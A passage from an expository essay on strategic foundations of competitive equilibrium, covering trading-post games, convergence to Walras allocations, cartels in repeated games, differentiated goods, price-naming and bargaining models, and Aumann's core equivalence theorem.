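where $s$ bounds a trader's holding of any good, $c$ bounds her net trade, and at least a fraction $\xi$ of traders offer at least $\xi$ units of each good. Suppose $s$ and $c$ are 1 and a quarter of the traders offer at least a quarter of a unit. The bound is then 3.3 percent for 1,000 traders and 0.32 percent for 10,000, so it shrinks at the same $1/n$ rate as the markdown in the log-utility market. *An asymptotic analysis of strategic behavior for exchange economies* (2017) also treats general sequences of economies and extends the analysis to traders with different information.

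The bound depends on $\xi$, which reflects the traders' behavior as well as their characteristics. Koutsougeras points out that no single value of $\xi$ works for all sequences of equilibria. In some sequences, the relative price of a good goes to zero and the equilibria approach one in which some markets are inactive, which typically isn't Walrasian. His theorem therefore covers sequences of equilibria that remain active in the limit.

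### Three sellers and no trade

Adding traders can start trade in a market that had none, but it doesn't always. Ghosal and Tonin give an example in *Noncooperative oligopoly in economies with infinitely many commodities and traders* where traders come in pairs of types, and each type wants the other's good. In the first pair, every trader holds two units of her own good and two of commodity money. A unit of her own good is worth 1/2 to her, a unit of money 2/3, and a unit of the other good 1. Everyone would gain from a swap, but with two traders of each type, the only equilibrium is no trade.

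The reason is market power on both sides. With $k$ traders of each type, the largest seller at a post supplies at least $1/k$ of the total, so she sells only if the price $p$ satisfies

$$\frac23\,p\left(1-\frac1k\right)\ge\frac12, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p\ge\frac34\cdot\frac{k}{k-1}.$$

The largest buyer bids only if $p \le \tfrac32\cdot\tfrac{k-1}{k}$. With two traders of each type, sellers accept no less than 1.50 and buyers pay at most 0.75. With three, the limits are 1.125 and 1, which still rules out trade. With four, they are 1 and 1.125, and there is an equilibrium in which each trader sells both units of her good at a price of 1 and spends all her money on the other good. Everyone ends up with two units of the good she prefers and two units of money. This is a Walras allocation, although the Walras equilibrium price is 1.50. The outcome therefore jumps from no trade to fully competitive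 trade when the number of traders of each type rises from three to four.

Convergence is possible but not guaranteed, because no trade remains an equilibrium however many times the economy is replicated. A convergence theorem therefore has to select sequences of equilibria with open markets, and an existence theorem has to show that such equilibria exist. Ghosal and Tonin guarantee existence by assuming that two types of trader value the first bit of every good other than money infinitely more than the money it costs. Every market then has an active equilibrium, and they prove that active equilibria converge to a Walras equilibrium under replication.

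### Can every Walras allocation be reached?

An economy may have several Walras equilibria, and the theorems so far don't show that finite markets come close to each of them. Sahi and Yao called this the more interesting question and left it open. Koutsougeras and Ziros report that the main positive result is due to Andreu Mas-Colell, who showed in 1982 that when a sequence of economies converges to a regular economy, Nash equilibria along the sequence approximate each of the limit's competitive equilibria. In a regular economy, excess demand crosses zero at each equilibrium price, so a small disturbance, such as market power in a large finite market, moves the equilibrium only slightly. If excess demand only touches zero, a small disturbance can move it away from zero and eliminate the equilibrium.

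Without regularity the claim can fail, even in a very simple invented market. Let $n$ traders own one unit of good 1 each and $n$ others one unit of good 2 each, and let everyone have utility $x_1 + x_2$. At equal prices nobody minds how much she trades, so a full swap of the two goods is a Walras allocation, and so is any smaller swap. In the continuum game, the full swap is also a Cournot-Nash allocation. With finitely many traders, the largest seller of good 1 needs a price of at least $n/(n-1)$ to make up for her markdown, and the largest buyer will pay at most $(n-1)/n$. These limits never meet. No trade is therefore the only equilibrium for every $n$, and no sequence of finite equilibria approaches the full swap. The damage is limited in this case, since everyone is equally happy with all of these allocations. (Sahi and Yao's assumptions rule out such a market, so it doesn't settle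 their question.)

Koutsougeras and Ziros avoid the need for regularity by adjusting the economy. They start from any Walras equilibrium, have each trader offer everything she owns and bid the cost of her Walras bundle, and then alter her tastes just enough to offset her influence on prices. The Walras allocation becomes an exact Nash allocation of the altered economy, and in a large economy the alteration is small. They assume smooth preferences and some further conditions on tastes and holdings. The linear market doesn't meet these assumptions, but it illustrates the idea. If each trader valued the other good at $n/(n-1)$ instead of 1, the full swap would be a Nash equilibrium. With a hundred traders on each side, that value is about 1.01.

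How reassuring this result is depends on how well we know people's tastes. An economist who can measure tastes only to within a few percent can't tell the two economies apart. But the result doesn't show that the traders in the original economy have an equilibrium near the Walras allocation, and in the linear market they have none.

### What a price-taker gives up

Traders may take prices as given, even when this isn't an exact equilibrium, if they could gain almost nothing by doing otherwise. Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, consider a consumer who faces the announced excess demand of everyone else and may announce any demand of her own. Her true competitive demand is generally not her best reply, but they show that the most she can gain by manipulation tends to zero as the economy grows through replication. The same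 holds if the economies converge to one at which the equilibrium price correspondence is continuous, meaning that a slight change in the economy can't make the set of equilibrium prices jump. Where the set can jump, one person's false announcement might create an equilibrium that wouldn't otherwise exist, so a tiny trader could have a large effect.

The log-utility market shows how small the gain can be. Traders there offer half a unit at any price, so it makes no difference whether the others announce demands or quantities. If they all take prices as given, a single seller who exploits them can raise the product of her holdings from 1/4 to

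$$\frac n2\left(n-\sqrt{n^2-1}\right).$$

This is worth 3.5 percent of her bundle with two sellers, 0.13 percent with ten and 0.001 percent with a hundred. The gain shrinks like $1/n^2$, because her influence on the price and the adjustment she wants to make both shrink like $1/n$.

Linear utility gives a slower rate. If everyone else in the linear market offers their whole unit, a seller's best reply gives her a utility of $2\bigl(n-\sqrt{n(n-1)}\bigr)$ instead of 1. She gains 17 percent with two sellers, 2.6 percent with ten and 0.25 percent with a hundred. To gain that 0.25 percent she cuts her offer in half, because her tastes give her no reason to stop earlier. Price-taking is thus within 0.25 percent of optimal with a hundred sellers, even though the market's only equilibrium is no trade. A proof that price-taking is nearly optimal doesn't show that an exact equilibrium lies nearby,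 though near-optimality may be more useful for most practical purposes.

Koutsougeras and Ziros prove a similar result for the trading-post game. In a large enough economy, the bids that produce a Walras allocation form an approximate Nash equilibrium, meaning that no trader can reach a bundle she would still prefer after losing a small fixed amount of every good. They also show that if the bundles traders can reach stay bounded, the sum of the gains available to traders, measured in money, stays below a constant, so the average gain tends to zero as the number of traders grows.

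### From Nash's theorem to a Walras equilibrium

Convergence also gives economists a way to prove that Walras equilibria exist. A standard proof instead turns the economy into a game by adding a fictitious auctioneer who chooses the prices. These prices determine each trader's budget set, and Nash's theorem doesn't cover such "generalized" games, where one player's choice limits what another may choose. *Twenty-two steps to Walrasian equilibrium* also objects on economic grounds. Each trader has to foresee the auctioneer's prices just to stay within her budget, whereas a robust market should work for people who know little about one another.

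A market game needs no auctioneer because prices follow from the bids. The limits on a trader's bid depend only on her own holdings or on a credit rule, so she can always make a permissible bid. Sahi and Yao's existence and convergence theorems together already yield a Walras equilibrium this way. The original economy may have only a few traders, who would all have market power if they played the game themselves. Adding copies of these traders makes their individual influence vanish.

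Sahi and Yao's proof requires Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and several pages of bounds. Pradeep Dubey and John Geanakoplos give a shorter proof in *From Nash to Walras via Shapley-Shubik*, using a trading-post game and only Nash's theorem. Traders in their game must still anticipate one another, as in any Nash equilibrium.

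## Is negligible weight sufficient or necessary for competitive outcomes?

The equivalence theorems concern markets that open once, trade finitely many goods, and compute prices from total bids and offers. If any of these features changes, traders without weight may gain market power, or traders with substantial weight may lose theirs.

### Sellers who remember

If a market opens every day, traders can respond tomorrow to what one of them did today. Suppose a continuum of sellers agree to hold back supply, and all of them will flood the market from tomorrow if even one sells too much today. A seller who cheats has no effect on today's price, but she changes every later price by triggering that response. The static argument requires prices to depend on individual actions only through totals. That premise fails here, because the others react to a single cheat even though the share of cheats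 is still zero.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, use a simple game that we can read as a cartel. Each of $N$ sellers decides every day whether to restrict her supply. Her payoff is the share of sellers who restrict, minus a constant if she does so herself. Take the constant to be 1/2. If everyone restricts, each seller gets 1/2 a day. A cheat gets $1 - 1/N$ for one day, so she gains less than 1/2. A public signal then reveals that someone cheated, the cartel breaks up for good, and she loses 1/2 on every later day. If a payoff tomorrow is worth $\delta$ times the same payoff today, her future loss is worth

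$$\frac12\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which is at least 1/2 whenever $\delta \ge 1/2$. The cartel can therefore survive with ten sellers or ten million.

Now suppose there is a continuum of sellers who observe only the share who restrict. If one seller cheats, this share is still 100 percent, so nobody reacts and everyone has a reason to cheat. Levine and Pesendorfer (1995), in *When Are Agents Negligible?*, call it a paradox that a dynamic model with finitely many agents can have radically different equilibria from one with a continuum. They show that the paradox arises generally in a simple strategic setting but disappears if players observe each other's actions with enough noise.

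To see why noise matters, suppose each seller in the finite cartel oversupplies by accident on 1 percent of days, independently of the others. Deliberate cheating changes the signal only if no other seller has slipped that day, which has probability $0.99^{N-1}$. This is 91 percent with ten sellers, 37 percent with a hundred and 0.004 percent with a thousand. If $\delta = 0.9$, a seller loses at most 4.5 when the cartel collapses. With a thousand sellers, cheating therefore adds less than 0.0002 to a seller's expected loss from collapse, while it gains her almost 0.5.

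Observing the exact share of sellers who restrict hardly helps to detect a single cheat. One cheat moves that share by $1/N$, while accidents typically move it by about $0.1/\sqrt N$. With 10,000 sellers, the accidents have ten times the effect of the cheat. Levine and Pesendorfer require that aggregate noise not vanish too quickly as the number of players grows. In the cartel, the accidents tend to average out, but slowly enough to hide any one seller's cheating. If their effect on the share shrank faster than $1/N$, a single cheat would still stand out.

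*Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets* (Green 1982, first published in 1980) had already applied this reasoning to collusion. George Stigler had described firms that keep to an agreement because rivals would detect and punish a breach. Green showed that in a market with many agents, each firm's actions are too hard to observe for such an agreement to hold unless information is extraordinarily precise. According to Sugaya and Wolitzky, his result requires the distribution of signals to vary continuously with the distribution of actions, which independent noise guarantees.

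Collusion may survive in large markets when sellers can observe each other perfectly. *Self-enforcing collusion in large dynamic markets* (1984) studies repeated quantity competition as the number of firms grows. Collusion remains possible in the limit if and only if demand grows as fast as the number of firms and the ordinary Cournot price stays strictly below the highest level that marginal cost can reach. Rising marginal cost limits how much a cheating firm wants to sell. With constant marginal cost, one firm could try to supply a large part of a growing market, so its gain from cheating would grow with the market.

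Cartels of small sellers exist. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite the government-sanctioned federation of Quebec maple syrup producers, which has more than 7,000 members and accounts for over 90 percent of Canadian production. Although the producers are small, they aren't anonymous, because the federation monitors each member's sales. It can also impound the syrup of anyone who breaks the rules. This fits Sugaya and Wolitzky's general result that the information needed to sustain cooperation grows in proportion to the number of players.

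However, being observed individually doesn't always give a small player influence. Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer (1998), in *When are nonanonymous players negligible?*, consider one large player who can observe each of many small players. If the observations are noisy and the large player has a bounded number of actions, the equilibria still converge to those of the continuum game, because the large player has too few actions to tailor its response to each small player.

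### One seller for every good

Aumann wrote that a continuum of goods would serve no useful purpose in his problem, since his theorem holds for any finite number of goods. But a trader can be negligible in the economy and still be the only supplier of a good.

Suppose there is a different painting $t$ for every $t$ between 0 and 1. Each painting has one seller, and one buyer who values it at 1 and every other painting at nothing. Each trader has measure zero. Even if every other painting sells for 0.5, seller $t$ can ask 0.9 and her buyer will pay. She is negligible relative to the whole population, but not relative to the supply that determines her price, because she provides all of it.

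*Nonatomic Economies and the Boundaries of Perfect Competition* (Ostroy and Zame, 1994) constructs an economy with a continuum of traders and a continuum of differentiated goods in which Walras equilibria exist but competition is imperfect. It distinguishes the absence of atoms from the thickness of markets. *Core equivalence with differentiated commodities* (Greinecker and Podczeck, 2017) summarises the two conditions that Ostroy and Zame found sufficient for the core and the Walras allocations to coincide. Markets are "physically thick" if every good has many suppliers, and "economically thick" if consumers are willing enough to substitute similar goods for each other.

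Either kind of thickness would limit the price seller $t$ can charge. If a continuum of sellers owned her variety, her buyer could go to another of them. Close substitutes would also limit her price. Suppose buyer $t$ values variety $s$ at $1 - |s-t|$. If the other paintings sell for 0.5, he will pay at most $0.5 + |s-t|$ for his favourite. A painting at distance 0.01 therefore limits seller $t$ to 0.51, and arbitrarily close ones bring her price down to 0.5.

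*Perfect competition in the continuous assignment model* (Gretsky, Ostroy and Zame, 1999) defines perfect competition as the inability of individuals to influence prices in their own favour. In its model of matching buyers with sellers, perfect competition depends on whether the total gains from trade are differentiable with respect to the population. When each buyer cares about only one variety, a second seller of variety $t$ would add nothing to the gains from trade, while losing the only seller would reduce them by 1. Because these two values differ, the gains are not differentiable, and the buyer and seller have something to bargain over.

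Other economists have looked for the missing condition in the number of traders relative to the number of goods. Rustichini and Yannelis (1990), in *What is Perfect Competition?*, require "many more" agents than commodities, defined by comparing the dimensions of two mathematical spaces. Any atomless set of traders meets this requirement when there are finitely many goods, but the unit interval measured by length isn't large enough when there are infinitely many. Tourky and Yannelis (2001), in *Markets with Many More Agents than Commodities*, call the requirement Aumann's "hidden" assumption. They construct an economy with a good for each point of $[0,1]$, in which trader $t$ especially desires good $t$, and find a core allocation that is not Walrasian.

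Tourky and Yannelis's example has less to do with market power than the example of the paintings does. To add up bundles of infinitely many goods, they admit only "strongly measurable" allocations. These give almost every trader none of almost every good, so a sizeable coalition can't give all its members their favourites. A more general integral would make many improvements available. Greinecker and Podczeck also show that the core can coincide with the Walras allocations without many more agents than goods. For differentiated goods, the thickness of each market therefore seems a better guide to competition than the number of traders.

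### When traders name prices

Negligible weight isn't necessary for a competitive outcome either. At a trading post, a seller chooses a quantity and accepts whatever price results. She has more market power there than if her rivals could undercut her price.

In the log-utility market with two sellers and two buyers, each seller offers only a third of a unit if traders choose quantities alone. If traders also choose prices, each seller names the lowest price she will accept and the most she will sell, and each buyer names the highest price he will pay and the most he will buy. The lowest asks and highest bids trade first, and each sale takes place at the seller's price.

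Suppose all four name a price of 1.20. Each seller would like to sell half a unit, as she would at any price, but each buyer wants only 0.417 units. If the sellers share these sales equally, each has a utility of −1.232. One of them can raise her utility to −1.212 by asking 1.19 and selling half a unit before her rival sells any. If everyone names 0.80, the buyers want more than the sellers offer, so a buyer gains by bidding slightly more to be served first. Even at a price of 1, a seller who sells less than she would like can cut her price slightly and take sales from her rival. The only outcome with trade in which no one gains by deviating is the Walras allocation, where each seller sells half a unit at a price of 1.

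This outcome is also stable. If the others all name a price of 1 for half a unit each, a seller who asks for a higher price sells nothing. She also can't raise the price by selling less, because the buyers won't pay more than 1. So although she supplies half the market, she faces the same choice as a price-taker.

Pradeep Dubey proved a general result of this kind in 1982, for games in which traders name both prices and quantities. With finitely many traders, equilibria are Walrasian if every market has at least two active buyers and two active sellers. Leo Simon and Jean-Pascal Benassy later studied related games.

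Having two traders on each side matters because a trader can undercut only if there is a rival. With one buyer and one seller, both could name a price of 1.20 and trade 0.417 units. The seller would like to sell more, but she can't do so by cutting her price, because the buyer has ordered only 0.417 units and there is no other seller whose sales she could take.

The Walras price of 1 also stops being an equilibrium if buyers don't name prices and only respond to the sellers' prices, as in Bertrand's and Edgeworth's theories of price competition. When one seller supplies half a unit at that price, she may serve one buyer completely and leave the other to her rival. This second buyer spends half a unit of money whatever the price, so the rival can charge 2, sell him a quarter of a unit, and raise her utility from −1.386 to −0.981. Edgeworth saw in 1897 that price competition can break down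 in this way when each seller can supply only part of the market.

### Bargaining in pairs

In many markets buyers and sellers meet in pairs and negotiate, and nobody collects everyone's orders. Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky modelled such a market in 1985, with a large population of traders. Each seller has one unit that is worthless to her, and each buyer values a unit at 1. In every period a seller meets a buyer with probability $\alpha$, and a buyer meets a seller with probability $\beta$. One member of the pair, chosen at random, proposes a price. Pairs that agree leave the market, and new traders replace them.

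A version in which pairs separate after a refusal is easy to solve. Let $V_s$ and $V_b$ be the values to a seller and a buyer of being in the market. Since both can wait for another partner, an agreement creates a gain of $G = 1 - \delta(V_s+V_b)$, which they split equally on average. Therefore

$$(1-\delta)V_s = \tfrac12\alpha G, \qquad (1-\delta)V_b = \tfrac12\beta G.$$

As traders discount the future less and $\delta$ approaches 1, the price approaches $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. If the market has twice as many buyers as sellers and every seller meets a buyer in each period, then $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 1/2$, and the price approaches 2/3.

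Whether 2/3 is a competitive price depends on which traders are included in supply and demand, so the same bargaining model can count for or against the competitive hypothesis. If all the traders present at one time met in a central market, the excess buyers would bid the price up to 1. On this comparison, competition fails even though no trader has any weight and traders lose almost nothing by waiting. Douglas Gale objected in 1987 that supply and demand should be measured by the buyers and sellers who enter the market over time. Equal numbers enter in a steady state, so supply equals demand at every price between 0 and 1, and 2/3 is as competitive as any other price in that range.

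In 1986 Gale had reached a competitive result with different rules. His traders enter the market once, hold divisible goods, and can trade with many randomly chosen partners before they leave to consume. They lose nothing by waiting. If some traders about to leave still valued the goods at different rates, another trader could wait until she met one of them and propose an exchange that benefited both. In equilibrium no such opportunities remain, and the final bundles form a Walras allocation. Gale developed this approach further in his 2000 book, *Strategic Foundations of General Equilibrium*.

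Such results can fail when traders remember past play, as in the cartel. Rubinstein and Wolinsky showed in 1990 that a market with finitely many traders who lose nothing by waiting can have noncompetitive equilibria if traders condition their behaviour on whom they have met and what happened. If partners are anonymous, the price is competitive.

### Coalitions that trade among themselves

Aumann's theorem reaches the Walras allocations without bids, posted prices or a bargaining procedure. It depends only on the core, which contains the allocations that no coalition can improve on. A coalition $S$ can carry out an alternative allocation $y$ if

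$$\int_S y(t)\,d\mu = \int_S w(t)\,d\mu,$$

so that its members use only the goods they brought. It improves on the current allocation if every member prefers $y(t)$ to what she has. Aumann counts only coalitions of positive size. A single trader may have a terrible bundle in a core allocation, because her complaint is as negligible as her supply.

In the log-utility market, suppose there are as many buyers as sellers, and each seller gets 0.6 units of the good and 0.6 of money, while each buyer gets 0.4 of each. With one buyer and one seller, this is in the core, since neither can do better alone. In a continuum, all the buyers can leave with three quarters of the sellers and give each of these sellers 0.52 units of the good and 0.69 of money, which she likes as much as 0.6 of each. Each buyer then gets 0.36 and 0.48, which he prefers to 0.4 of each, so he can give up a little to make the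 sellers better off too.

As the market grows, coalitions can leave out a smaller fraction of one side, which makes even slightly unequal divisions vulnerable. Among efficient allocations that treat identical traders alike, a division that gives each seller a share $c \ge \tfrac12$ of both goods is in the core only if

$$c \le \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{(n-1)/n}}.$$

| Traders on each side | Largest share for sellers in the core |
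|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 58.6% |
| 10 | 51.3% |
| 100 | 50.1% |
| Continuum | 50% |

The Walras allocation gives both sides equal shares. Edgeworth studied this shrinking core in 1881, and Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf extended the result in 1963 to any fixed number of trader types and goods. Aumann objected that their approach needs many identical traders of each type. His continuum allows every trader to be different, and he doesn't require preferences to be convex, complete or transitive.

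Every Walras allocation is in the core. If each member $t$ of a coalition preferred some bundle $y(t)$ to their Walras bundle, $y(t)$ would cost more at the Walras prices than that member's holdings. Together, these bundles would cost more than the coalition's total holdings, so the coalition could not provide them from what it owns.

For the converse, Aumann considers the net trades that would make each trader better off than in a given core allocation. Suppose some traders would give up one unit of good 1 for one of good 2, and others would give up three units of good 2 for three of good 1. A coalition with three times as many of the first group as of the second could carry out all these trades. Atomlessness ensures that groups in the right proportions exist, whereas a finite market may lack them. Since a core allocation rules out such coalitions, Aumann can show that all the desirable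 net trades lie on one side of a plane through the origin. The plane's coefficients are the Walras prices, at which no trader can afford anything she prefers to her own allocation.

The coalition in the log-utility example could achieve the same bundles with only one percent of the buyers and three quarters of a percent of the sellers. A 1972 theorem by Birgit Grodal, which Evren and Hüsseinov (2008) discuss, concerns this veto power of small coalitions in atomless economies. Very small groups can matter in the core even though individuals don't, provided their members can find each other and agree on a deal.

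### Same allocations, different reasons

Codognato and colleagues combine Aumann's theorem with Codognato and Ghosal's to show that, in atomless economies with finitely many goods, the core, the Walras allocations and the Cournot-Nash allocations of the window game coincide. This makes the competitive prediction more robust, because it holds whether traders act alone in an anonymous market or form coalitions, as long as the markets are linked.

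Both theorems assume that no trader has weight, so they aren't independent evidence that real markets are competitive. In a market with large traders, the core can remain competitive while the Cournot-Nash allocations do not. The price-naming game reaches the Walras allocation with just two large traders on each side. So you can't infer from competitive prices in an actual market that its traders are small. Prices may also be uncompetitive among small traders if they can monitor one another or supply unique goods.

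The core also doesn't explain how prices form. Koutsougeras and Ziros object that the prices in core theorems seem to appear "magically", so we can't tell whether a trader could gain by manipulating them. They extend their trading-post results for large finite economies from Walras allocations to all core allocations, which requires small transfers of income between traders. These results support price-taking as an approximation, but the explanation comes from the market game and its rule for setting prices.
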